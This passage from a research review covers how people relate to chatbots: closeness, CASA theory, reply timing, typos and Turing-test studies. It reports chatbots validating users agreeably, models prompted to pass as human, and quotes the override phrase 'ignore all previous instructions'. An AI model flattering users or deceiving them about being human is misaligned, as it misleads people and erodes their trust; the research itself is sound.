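Users can still edit their messages to a chatbot, but they may take less trouble over them. The students in Walther's study generally took more trouble over messages to partners they found desirable. Kleinert's participants wrote about 182 words when they believed their partner was an AI, compared with 198 when they believed it was human. People who wrote more also felt closer to their partner, with a correlation of 0.26. Kleinert and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation,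 which may have limited closeness. But people could equally have written less because they already felt less close.

Shorter messages are not necessarily less personal. The share of self-disclosing words in participants' answers was almost the same under both labels. *Digital Confessions* similarly found, in an experiment with 286 people, that those who talked to a chatbot described their disclosures as about as intimate as those who talked to a human did. People therefore seem to open up to a chatbot much as they do to another person, though with somewhat less effort.

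### A partner trained to please

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, which favours replies that people like. This could make a chatbot unusually good at feedback. Walther describes an experiment in which pairs chatted about hamburgers while one member tried to make the other like or dislike them. How much the other person liked them depended on how far the two agreed on the topic. Chatbots agree readily, and *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) compares their usual manner to the "yes-and" rule of improvised theatre, where each performer accepts what the last one said and builds on it.

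People who use AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, report something like a loop. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman recalled that her companion had ended an essay by thanking its "human partner". She asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and she said yes. Others said that their companions became better at validating them over time, and one turned to hers more often because she could count on it to agree. These recollections cannot show whether the companions or the users had changed.

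*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot that resembles them. Similarity is relevant to idealisation as well as feedback, because Walther describes receivers as tending to assume that an unseen partner is like themselves. Each participant chatted with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4.1, knowing that both were AI, and then rated six statements, such as "I felt that they understood me", on a scale from −2 to +2.

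In the first experiment, one version of the chatbot wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. The 89 participants generally preferred the calm version (0.61, against −0.20 for the anxious one), but the more anxious a participant was, the more they liked the anxious version (correlation 0.30). In the second experiment, with 97 people, more extroverted participants felt closer to an extroverted version (correlation 0.28), but introverts had no matching preference for an introverted one.

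In their third experiment, which they registered in advance, Castiello and colleagues had 100 people fill in a personality questionnaire. One version of the chatbot then imitated each person's personality, and another imitated the exact opposite. On average, people felt closer to the version that matched them, by 0.57 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium effect, though 36% did not prefer it.

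Similarity may not fully explain the preference, because the version that imitated the participant also wrote far more positive messages and fewer negative ones. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so a chatbot with the opposite personality is rather disagreeable, and agreeable participants preferred the imitation particularly strongly. Participants may have preferred the imitation partly because it was more pleasant. This objection applies less to the first two experiments, where everyone met the same two versions and preferences still varied with personality, but the correlations were modest.

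The instructions and the questionnaire are also reasons for some caution. Castiello and colleagues told participants that the aim was to see whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person, which invited them to treat it as one. Some of the questionnaire's statements were directly about feeling similar or different, so a successful imitation would raise the score almost by definition. Still, the scores closely followed those on an established measure of connection in conversation. Northeastern University's *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* (2026) reports a further study that points to the same conclusion.

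In the first and third experiments, participants also wrote more positively to the version that wrote more positively to them. This would become a feedback loop if the chatbot also adapted to the user. In the first two experiments, the researchers limited the chatbot's memory to the last eight turns to keep its style from drifting towards the participant's.

Walther's feedback loop also takes time to develop, and these chats were short. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed 110 users of AI companions who tried a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. A feedback loop could explain this, but so could familiarity or a habit the users brought from their companions. A better test would compare a chatbot that adapts to its user with one that doesn't, and check whether users also come to see themselves as the chatbot describes them.

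The loop with a chatbot would differ from Nell and Tom's because Tom has opinions of his own and will find out in September whether Nell does the washing-up. A companion app may never produce such a correction. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, warns that instant affirmation can become easier than putting up with disagreement.

### Feeling close without attributing a mind

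Kleinert's participants rated closeness by choosing how much two circles overlapped, and they could choose a large overlap without any view on whether their partner could think or feel. People become attached to the narrator of a novel even though they know the narrator does not exist, and many users seem to relate to chatbots in a similar way. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes people who were deeply attached to chatbots but denied that the chatbots were sentient or had rights, a tension it calls "bounded personhood". In *Beyond human bonds* (2026), Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues found that relationships with chatbots deepened through self-disclosure, as human ones do, but users often did not expect anything in return.

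Believing that a chatbot has a mind may still make closeness easier. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, had people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character they had created in the companion app Replika. Beforehand, some participants read that Jackie's warmth came from "deep mind and emotion", while the others read that Jackie had no mind and was engineered to seem warm. After the chat, participants rated Jackie's potential as a companion.

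The description of a mind made people somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in tune with Jackie, but it did not change how far they thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. People's existing beliefs about AI were also linked to their answers, along both dimensions of mind attribution. Those who credited AI with more agency saw more potential for inspiration, while those who credited it with more experience saw more potential for feeling in tune. These links are correlations, so a general enthusiasm for AI might partly explain them.

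The conversation does not appear to have persuaded people that Jackie had feelings. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated AI in general at 2.31 for experience before the chat, and rated Jackie at 2.29 afterwards. For agency, the averages were 4.24 and 3.92. These differences do not strictly measure change, because the first ratings were of AI in general and the second were of Jackie, who also had a pictured face as well as text. But if fifteen minutes of friendly chat were enough to make most people attribute feelings to a chatbot, Jackie's experience rating should have been higher. Kleinert's participants grew noticeably closer to a supposed AI in about the same time, which suggests that closeness can develop well before people believe a chatbot has a mind.

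## Do people bring their texting expectations to chatbots?

Someone who answers a chatbot's apology with "no worries" may only be repeating a habit from texting friends. Since the 1990s, when Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began the "computers are social actors" (CASA) experiments, researchers have argued about how automatic such habits are. Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed these experiments in *Machines and Mindlessness* and concluded that people apply social rules and expectations to computers mindlessly, that is, without considering whether those rules and expectations make sense for a computer.

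Many of the experiments tested whether a known finding about how people treat one another still held when a computer replaced one of the people. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) describes several. Participants rated a computer more favourably when it was on their team, and they preferred computers that flattered them. They thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice knew more about computers.

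Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves argued that the brain never evolved a separate way of reacting to machines that talk or give praise because, for almost all of human history, only other people did these things. They thought the social reaction to such machines was the same in every group they had tested, regardless of age or knowledge. They distinguished this reaction from a sincere belief that a machine has human traits, which they thought took effort to keep up. CASA is therefore a theory about social responses rather than mind attribution.

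If the theory is right, people should bring their texting habits to any chatbot that sends them messages, and keep doing so no matter how many chatbots they use.

### Are people still polite to computers?

People usually give kinder feedback on a lesson when the teacher asks for it than when someone else does. In the original study, published in 1994, Nass and his colleagues wanted to know whether people would be polite to a computer in the same way.

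Each participant read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a test, which the computer marked before praising its own teaching. The participant then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one, with only ten students in each group. Very little about the program would prompt politeness, since it had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I".

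Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. This time ratings averaged 5.7 on both machines. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as the original one, though it could have missed a small one.

Heyselaar acknowledges that participants may instead have been polite on both computers because they thought the first would receive what they typed on the second, since people today often assume that computers share data over the internet. Consistent with this, both averages in the new experiment were close to the original polite score of 5.6. But Dutch students in 2022 may simply use a rating scale differently from Stanford students in the 1990s, so the similarity is weak evidence.

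Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. As evidence, Heyselaar cites studies that found social reactions to new technologies, such as a voice-activated navigation system in 2005, and others that found none to more familiar ones, such as a text chatbot in 2003. This grouping is not very convincing because most people in 2003 had little experience of chatbots. The replication involved only one kind of computer at one point in time, so it could not test whether novelty mattered.

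The replication counts against the claim that these reactions are universal and permanent. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the program in both experiments taught users and marked a quiz but did not hold a conversation.

### Habits learned from machines

Gambino and colleagues had already proposed a different revision. They describe social habits as scripts, which are remembered sequences of what people do in familiar situations. For example, someone ordering a beer in an unfamiliar bar knows roughly what to say and when to pay. Nass and Moon thought people use their scripts for dealing with humans when they deal with computers. Gambino and colleagues argue that people have now dealt with machines long enough to learn scripts specific to machines, and that people can follow these just as mindlessly.

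A customer who types "refund status" into a shop's chat window, with no greeting and no "please", may be following this kind of script. Most people would find the same message rude from a friend, but the customer may not have thought about manners.

This proposal makes it harder to interpret studies in which people fail to treat a machine socially. Gambino and colleagues think participants may have noticed the machine and deliberately treated it as one, or may have slipped into a machine script without thinking. Their paper reviews other people's experiments and reports no new ones, so the main support for machine scripts is that they would explain why results for CASA have been mixed. They also point out how much experience people have gained with technology. The share of American adults with a smartphone, for example, rose from 35% in 2011 to 81% in 2019.

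A chat window could call up habits from messaging people or from using automated services, and the two often conflict. People wait a while for a friend's reply and answer the friend's small talk, but they expect an automated service to answer at once and may skip its small talk.

### How people write when they think nobody is there

If the chat window alone triggered texting habits, people should write to a program much as they write to a person. Shechtman and Horowitz tested something close to this in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003). They asked 130 students to imagine being stranded in a desert after a plane crash and to rank 12 items, such as a torch and a mirror, by usefulness. Each student then discussed each item, by typing, with a partner who had ranked them differently.

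Half of the students believed the partner was a computer program, and the others believed it was a student in the next room, because that is what the researchers had told them. The conditions were otherwise the same, with replies that came from one set of prepared comments and appeared after a delay in the same window.

Students who thought they were writing to a person averaged 34.9 words per comment, against 27.9 for those who thought they were writing to a program, and spent about 17 seconds longer on each one. The content differed much more than the length. The researchers counted remarks bearing on the relationship between the partners, including compliments, personal disclosures, questions such as "What do you think?" and hostile comments. Students made an average of 11.9 such remarks to a supposed person and 2.8 to a supposed program. Two readers who did not know what the students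 had been told guessed correctly 79% of the time whether a student thought the partner was a person or a program.

The readers drew up their list of remarks from the same conversations in which they later counted them, which may have exaggerated the difference somewhat. Even so, a fourfold difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically treat a conversational program like a person. But the students still made about one social remark for every four comments they sent to the supposed program.

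The gap in length was about 8% in the more recent study by Kleinert and colleagues, compared with 20% in the desert puzzle. Kleinert's participants were answering personal questions, so they had to write about themselves whoever was reading. Together, the two studies suggest that people cut back most on remarks a task does not call for, such as compliments and asides. They do not show that people have become more sociable with machines.

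### Replies that arrive too quickly

The German airline Lufthansa once slowed down its chatbot, Mildred, because customers complained that it answered instantly. But some designers have advised making chatbots as fast as possible. In some experiments, people thought a chatbot seemed more human when it paused before replying, while in others they liked it less when it did.

In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) suspected that the effect of a chatbot's response time depended on what users were used to. Of these studies, their experiment comes closest to testing whether people bring texting expectations to chatbots.

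Gnewuch and colleagues start from expectancy violations theory, which the communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed to explain how people react to behavior such as someone standing too close to them. According to the theory, when people behave unexpectedly, others notice, try to work out why, and judge them accordingly. Gnewuch and colleagues applied this to the speed of replies. Somebody who has never used a chatbot can only draw on chatting with people, through apps such as WhatsApp, and people need time to read and type. An instant reply would therefore surprise a newcomer and make them think about what they were dealing with, which should interrupt the automatic social reaction that CASA describes. Somebody who has used chatbots expects instant replies, so a delay would surprise them.

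The researchers brought 202 people, recruited from a university's student pool, into a laboratory in Karlsruhe. Each participant received an invented phone bill and asked a chatbot whether a different plan would save money. The instructions made clear that the chatbot was not a human. It replied to 67 participants in less than half a second and to the other 135 in 2.3 seconds on average. The wording of the dialogue was the same for both groups, and conversations lasted about five minutes.

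Afterwards, participants rated their sense of social presence from 1 to 7, using statements such as "I felt a sense of human warmth in the chatbot." They also reported how often they used chatbots. The 92 who had never used one counted as newcomers, and the other 110 as experienced users.

The delay raised social presence by 0.69 points among newcomers (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.23) and lowered it by 0.51 points among experienced users (0.01 to 1.02). The two effects were statistically different (p < 0.01). The table compares each group with newcomers who received instant replies, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and sociability. The last figure is calculated from the others.

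| Participants | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| New to chatbots | baseline | +0.69 |
| Had used chatbots before | +1.13 | about +0.6 |

Newcomers and experienced users felt about the same degree of social presence when the chatbot delayed its replies. But when it replied instantly, newcomers found it much less sociable than experienced users did. This fits the idea that instant replies seem unlike a person's to newcomers.

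The result for experienced users is harder to explain. If only expectations mattered, experienced users with instant replies should have felt about as much social presence as newcomers with delayed ones, since neither group was surprised. The experienced users' estimated score was about 0.4 points higher, although the researchers did not test this comparison. The researchers could randomly assign reply speed but not prior chatbot use, so experienced users may simply like chatbots more, as people who dislike them tend not to use them.

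More than half of even the experienced users used chatbots only once or twice a year, according to Gnewuch and colleagues' participant appendix. The confidence interval for this group's reaction to the delay also came within 0.01 points of zero, so the finding that delay puts off experienced users is less certain than the finding that it helps with newcomers.

Social presence also affected how willing people were to use the chatbot again. The effect was about twice as strong for newcomers as for experienced users, who seem to have cared more about whether the chatbot found them a cheaper phone plan.

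### Were the newcomers thinking of texting?

Gnewuch and colleagues inferred the influence of texting from newcomers' lack of earlier experience with chatbots. They did not ask newcomers what they expected or where their expectations came from. They considered asking about expected reply times beforehand, but this would have drawn attention to what they were testing.

This is a reasonable inference, but newcomers have other experiences to draw on. People also pause before answering in spoken conversation, so someone who had never texted might still find an instant answer odd. Newcomers may also have picked up ideas about chatbots from films or friends.

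The length of the delay is another reason to doubt that newcomers expected the chatbot to keep a texter's pace. In one example from the appendix, the chatbot waited 1.9 seconds before sending a 15-word message. No friend could read a text and type that much so quickly. If newcomers had expected a texter's pace, the delayed replies should have seemed almost as strange to them as the instant ones. They may instead have expected only that answering takes some time.

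The researchers also compared a fixed delay of 2.3 seconds with one that depended on each message's complexity, so that a simple greeting appeared at once and a complicated reply could take several seconds. The variable delay is closer to how people text, but participants did not feel more social presence with it. With only 63 and 72 people in the two groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it gave no sign that people were applying detailed knowledge of how friends time their messages.

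The researchers also could not have separated heavy texters from light ones, because 194 of the 202 participants used messaging apps every day and the other eight used them once or twice a week. Newcomers and experienced users were therefore nearly all practised texters, but they differed in their experience of chatbots. The experiment thus gives better evidence that people learn expectations from machines than that they bring them from texting, so it supports Gambino and colleagues more directly than it supports Nass and Moon.

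These chatbots also predate modern language models. The researchers submitted their paper in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, and their chatbot followed a prepared dialogue about phone plans. Students who have never used a chatbot are presumably much rarer now. Experienced users' expectations have probably changed too. Many chatbots now print their answers gradually and some take a long time on difficult questions, so a two-second pause may no longer surprise anyone.

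An earlier experiment by the same team found a similar pattern with another timing cue, the typing indicator that shows a reply is on its way. *The Chatbot is typing* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) compared two indicator designs and found that graphical ones increased social presence, but only among people new to chatbots. The researchers called these results preliminary. They would make sense if newcomers associate the indicator with a person typing, while experienced users have learned to see it as decoration or a loading symbol.

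Neither experiment measured whether people thought the chatbot was human or could think and feel. At most, the findings show that timing affects how sociable a chatbot seems to people who know it is a machine but are not used to such machines.

### Typing errors and second thoughts

A typo in a friend's message suggests that the friend was in a hurry and that a person typed the message. Some designers have therefore wondered whether a few typos would make a chatbot seem more human.

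*Is Making Mistakes Human?* (Bührke, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 228 people who used a chatbot to book an electric bicycle. Half used a plain chatbot that gave instructions such as "Enter the date:". The others used a more human-like one called Laura, which included emoticons in its messages and showed blinking dots while it prepared its replies. In each half, some participants received messages with deliberate errors, such as "Heloo" for "Hello", based on a classification of mistakes that human typists make. The table gives the average scores, where higher means more human-like or more social presence.

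| Chatbot | Humanness, no errors | Humanness, with errors | Social presence, no errors | Social presence, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.33 | 3.85 | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| Human-like (Laura) | 6.50 | 5.76 | 3.76 | 3.13 |

The errors made Laura seem less human and did not make the other chatbot seem significantly more human. Laura's errors also appeared to reduce social presence, but this result narrowly missed the significance threshold, which the researchers had made stricter because scores varied much more in some groups than in others.

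Participants' comments suggest why the errors did not help. Several blamed the developer, and one wrote that typing errors were "a sign of unprofessionalism". Laura had told participants that she was not human, so they had no reason to read the errors as those of a person typing in a hurry. This suggests that texting cues don't always keep their usual meaning when a chatbot uses them. An error might still influence someone who is unsure whether the sender is human, as in a Turing test.

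The other features had a much larger effect. Laura scored far higher than the plain chatbot on both measures, even though participants knew she was a program. But the researchers added her name, emoticons, dots, delays and chattier wording all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Their measure of humanness was also rather broad. Participants rated how competent and conscientious the chatbot seemed, as well as how human-like, and people could rate a well-designed booking service highly on the first two without thinking it had a mind.

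In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) tested a chatbot that hesitated and corrected itself as it typed. They built three versions using a language model from the GPT-3.5 family. One replied normally, another paused while typing, and a third paused and also visibly deleted, inserted or replaced words. Participants chatted about hobbies with all three and did not know whether their partners were human.

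The version that paused and corrected itself scored 2.9 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.5 for the normal version and 1.7 for the one that only paused. Six participants liked the self-correcting version best, three the normal one and two the one that only paused. However, the analysis included only 11 people, and the differences were not statistically significant. The chatbots also tended to forget what had already been said, which some participants gave as a reason for finding them robotic.

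Even a larger experiment of this kind would not quite test texting habits. Most messaging apps hide a message until it is sent, so texters rarely see each other revise their wording. A participant who found visible corrections thoughtful was probably drawing on a general idea of how people think and write. Another participant found the corrections somewhat "creepy" because they seemed like an attempt to mimic human behaviour.

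### Chatty wording and a human face

Emoji and small talk are more familiar to texters than visible corrections. Tsai and Chuan (2024) studied emoji and small talk in *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, using chatbots they built for Red Bull and tested on consumers in Taiwan. The chattier chatbots greeted people with emoji, asked how their day was going, and sent funny memes to cheer them up if it was going badly. Some of the chatbots had a human name and face.

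The chatty style improved people's reactions, partly by making the chatbot seem warmer. The human name and face improved reactions less reliably. Tsai and Chuan concluded that brands should not use them by default, and that a chatbot with them also needs plenty of friendly conversation. Perhaps a human face leads people to expect a human style, so brief, formal messages disappoint them.

The result suggests that how a chatbot writes can matter more than whether it has a portrait beside its messages, which is relevant to text chat because users see mostly writing. It is weaker evidence about texting habits, because people also like a cheerful greeting from a shop assistant, and Tsai and Chuan changed the emoji, memes and small talk together, so their separate effects can't be distinguished. They measured warmth, enjoyment and opinions of the brand, not whether the chatty chatbot seemed to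 have more of a mind.

### Chatbots among a person's contacts

Some chatbots run in the apps people use to text their friends rather than on a company's website. Gnewuch and colleagues note that developers created more than 300,000 chatbots for Facebook Messenger alone after a surge of interest in 2016. A chatbot there can appear in the same list of conversations as a sister or a colleague, and its messages can arrive with the same notification sound. If a familiar setting triggers texting habits, the effect should be strongest in these apps.

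Texting habits may also have little effect, because automatic delivery notices and login codes arrive in the same apps and people may simply expect another machine. Gambino and colleagues add that CASA applies only when people see a machine as the source of a message, whereas a messaging app is usually just a channel for messages from other people. Users might therefore attribute more of a mind to a chatbot in their contact list if they half-assume that somebody is behind it, or less of one if they contrast it with the real people listed around it.

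The experiments described here cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because none of them varied where the chatbot appeared. Bührke and colleagues used a web page they had made, Tsai and Chuan put their chatbots on imitation brand websites, and Gnewuch and colleagues' 2022 study changed only the speed of the replies. Researchers could test this simply by giving people the same chatbot, with the same label and replies, either in their usual messaging app or on a website.

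A direct test of habit would also have to measure how people text. Suppose two people have never used a chatbot, and one has friends who answer within seconds while the other's friends take hours. If people bring their texting expectations to chatbots, an instant reply should seem less strange to the first person than to the second. Someone who takes "ok." from a friend as a sign of annoyance should also find a chatbot colder when it ends a short message with a full stop. Researchers would need to ask both people whether the chatbot could plan or feel, as well as how warm the conversation seemed. Until they do, they can only infer from newcomers' reactions that texting habits influence mind attribution.

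## Are humans and chatbots harder to tell apart in text?

In a Turing test, people judge from typed messages whether their partner is human, and a typo or a slow reply might help them decide. The test has two main versions. In the two-party version, a judge chats with one partner, called the witness, and then says whether it is a human or a machine. In the three-party version, which is closer to Turing's own, the judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time and picks the human. Judges aren't asked in either version whether the witness can plan or feel, so the results show whether people think it is human, not whether they attribute a mind to it.

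### Scoring a two-party test

Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A fifth acted as human witnesses, and the rest were judges. Each judge had one five-minute conversation with a witness in a window designed to look like a messaging app. The witness was a person, one of two OpenAI language models (GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5), or ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s.

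Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% of the time, and real people 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen concluded that people could not identify GPT-4, because 54% was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. But the judges called real people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, so they could tell the two apart a little, although they made many mistakes about both.

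The comparison with 50% is misleading because of response bias, a judge's general leaning towards one answer. A trusting judge who calls nearly everyone human will make any chatbot look convincing, and a suspicious judge will make the same chatbot look poor. Researchers who want to remove this leaning use a measure called discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(human rated human) − z(machine rated human)

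Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that judges label humans and machines "human" equally often, so they can't tell the two apart. The table applies the formula to the 2024 results.

| Witness | Judges who said "human" | z | d′ (compared with real people) |
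|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 67% | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| ELIZA | 22% | −0.77 | 1.21 |

An unbiased judge who met equal numbers of people and machines would be right about 57% of the time with GPT-4 (d′ = 0.34) and about 73% of the time with ELIZA (d′ = 1.21). ELIZA was therefore much easier to tell from a person than GPT-4 was, but with either one the judge would beat chance and still make mistakes.

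Suppose a more suspicious group of judges called real people human 40% of the time and GPT-4 28% of the time. GPT-4 would seem to have failed badly, with a score not far above ELIZA's. But d′ would be 0.33, almost the same as before, because these judges would be no better at telling GPT-4 from a person and would only say "machine" more often. People could easily become more suspicious from one year to the next as they hear more about what chatbots can do.

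### Choosing between two witnesses

A three-party test handles response bias differently. The judge knows that exactly one witness is human, so a general tendency to answer "human" doesn't affect the result. The judge can also compare the machine with an actual person instead of with an idea of how people write. Jones and Bergen expected this to make the test harder for machines, and they cite earlier three-party tests in which judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

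Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a three-party test, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They analysed 1,023 games played by 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. In each game, the judge saw two chats side by side and had up to five minutes to question both witnesses, one human and one machine. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

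| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with a persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The results for ELIZA suggest that the two versions of the test measure much the same ability. Under the usual assumptions, a d′ of 1.21 in a two-party test means that judges who see both witnesses together should pick the human about 80% of the time. They did so 77% of the time.

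Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt as the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have picked it half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI copies of people, argues that a judge who is reliably wrong still counts as telling the two apart. Jones and Bergen argue, however, that people also vary in how human they seem. If two real people competed, judges might consistently pick one of them, and nobody would conclude that the other had failed to be human.

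Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute test with 15-minute games, 205 new participants and the same persona prompt. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, compared with 56% for Llama and 17% for ELIZA. GPT-5's lead over real people was only marginally significant, but even with the extra time, judges could not reliably identify it as the machine.

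### Did GPT-4.5 succeed by texting like a person?

Even without a persona, GPT-4.5's prompt included a description of the game, some recent news, and the instruction, "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." The persona version added a character, whom Jones and Bergen describe as "a young person who is introverted, knowledgeable about internet culture, and uses slang". The model, the messaging window and the rule for delaying replies were the same, so the character seems to have raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%.

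When GPT-4o had no persona and wrote in its usual manner, judges picked it as the human about as rarely as they picked ELIZA, although GPT-4o was far better at conversation. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

Jones and Bergen used a similar character in their two-party test, with a prompt that asked for very short messages, slang and occasional spelling mistakes. They chose it after trying many prompts in an earlier public experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, where judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games when it used the best prompt. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones considers it "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people.

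The character GPT-4.5 played was young and introverted and used slang, so texting style may not fully explain its success. Introversion affects what someone talks about as well as how they write, and it gives a witness an excuse for short or evasive answers, while youth makes it plausible not to know things. Jones and Bergen did not test these features separately, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 36% to 73% came from slang alone.

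Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation. Avoiding obvious faults is not enough in a three-party game, where the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is trying to win. GPT-4.5's success therefore shows that it could hold a sensible conversation, since judges would not have chosen it for its slang if its answers had made no sense. But when both witnesses can do that, style could easily decide which one the judge takes to be human. The human witnesses had no instructions to adopt a persona, and some presumably wrote in careful sentences that judges associated with AI. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

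In a simple experiment, researchers could give the human witnesses the same character as GPT-4.5, or have software rewrite everyone's messages in one style before the judge sees them. If judges still picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often, its advantage would have to come from what it said.

### What judges asked and what they noticed

In the three-party games, judges mostly chatted the way people do when they text someone new. Most conversations (61%) involved small talk about the witness's day or job, and half involved opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning, although Turing had imagined judges asking about arithmetic, chess and poetry.

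When judges explained their choices, their most common reasons were writing style (27%), such as a typo, and how the conversation flowed (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. In the two-party test, style made up 43% of the reasons, and judges often cited an informal tone or mistakes in spelling and grammar as evidence that a witness was human. A typo can therefore still suggest a person when the reader doesn't know who is writing, although typos did not make the bicycle-booking chatbot Laura seem more human.

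Judges also used timing, with mixed results. One decided that GPT-4 was human because it took a while to answer a question about Addis Ababa, as though it had stopped to search the internet. Another was completely certain that a human witness was an AI, partly because of the slow replies. Timing is a sensible cue among friends, but a delay can mean that someone is looking something up, is distracted or has a slow computer. Here it could also mean that a program was timing its reply by a character count.

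In the three-party games, judges were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model abandon its prompt. Few judges did either. Questions about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least useful, perhaps because language models learn from so much human writing on these subjects. One of the reasons that most often led to a correct choice was that a witness did not know something an AI would know.

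Researchers did not assign these questions at random, so the judges who tried jailbreaks may have been better judges to begin with. The most useful questions may also change from one model to another. In the 2024 test, judges were more accurate than average when they asked about human experience (75%) or logic and maths (78%), but some of them were talking to ELIZA, which could not answer either kind of question.

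Experience with chatbots did not reliably make judges more accurate. In their early public experiment, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. In the later tests, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. None of the tests measured how much judges texted. Older judges did worse in the 2024 test, possibly because they had less practice with texting, but age made no consistent difference in the three-party games.

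### A Finnish test in which informal writing misled judges

A model that imitates young Americans may be less convincing in a language with far less training text. Finnish is a hard test because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) therefore predicted in *Cultural Competence in Context* that Finnish judges would identify OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance.

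Their judges sent a question to a person and to the model, saw both answers together and guessed which was human. They did this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Of the 36 people who finished, 17 were right (47%), 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The prediction therefore failed, but the sample was small. Among the 33 judges who decided, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 68%, so Finns in general might be right up to two-thirds of the time.

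Sixteen judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that a person had written an answer. In the 23 rounds where they did so, they were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. In one example, the judge chose an answer with a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna" as the human one. A person had actually written the other answer, which used complete sentences and recommended buying Bitcoin at 18.

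This is the clearest sign so far that an ordinary texting cue can mislead people. In earlier imitation games, where people pretended to belong to another group, language was consistently the most reliable way to spot the impostor. Half of the Finnish judges also relied on language in their first round. Judges who thought about the typical strengths and weaknesses of language models did better, although that result fell just short of statistical significance.

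The model had also written its own persona prompt. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for instructions for a convincing imitator. Its suggestions included playing a Finn aged 18 to 35 who uses incomplete sentences and is "accustomed to typing quickly on a phone". Jones and Bergen had found that GPT-4.5 did not work out how to seem human when merely told to, so they had to supply the persona themselves. The newer model apparently could devise one, at least when asked to plan in advance.

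However, judges in this test could not use answer length or response time to tell the witnesses apart, because the researchers told the model to match the length of the human's answer and showed both answers at the same time. Games also lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, so they were more like a written interview than a quick exchange of texts.

### Group chats in the TuringHotel

Message length mattered a good deal in an experiment that did not control it. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), people and chatbots chatted in groups of four for three minutes with no set topic, and then each participant marked which of the others they thought were human. The study involved 17 people and 19 chatbots, which ran on fairly small models that anyone can download.

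The people wrote about five words per message, as one would expect in a hurried group chat. The chatbots wrote more than three times as much and sent more messages. People made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the chatbots. Of the four models, the one that made the most spelling mistakes was the hardest for people to identify as a chatbot, and the one that made the fewest was the easiest. This fits the idea that typos make a writer seem human, but four models are too few to establish it.

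People's accuracy was 72%, which is hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues say an answer counted as correct only if it identified every human in the room and nobody else, so random guessing would succeed one time in eight. But they also report that people found 66% of the humans, and that only half of those they marked as human were. These numbers are consistent if the 72% is instead the share of individual participants that people classified correctly. In that case, about 28% of the participants they judged were human, and someone who called everybody a machine would also have scored 72%.

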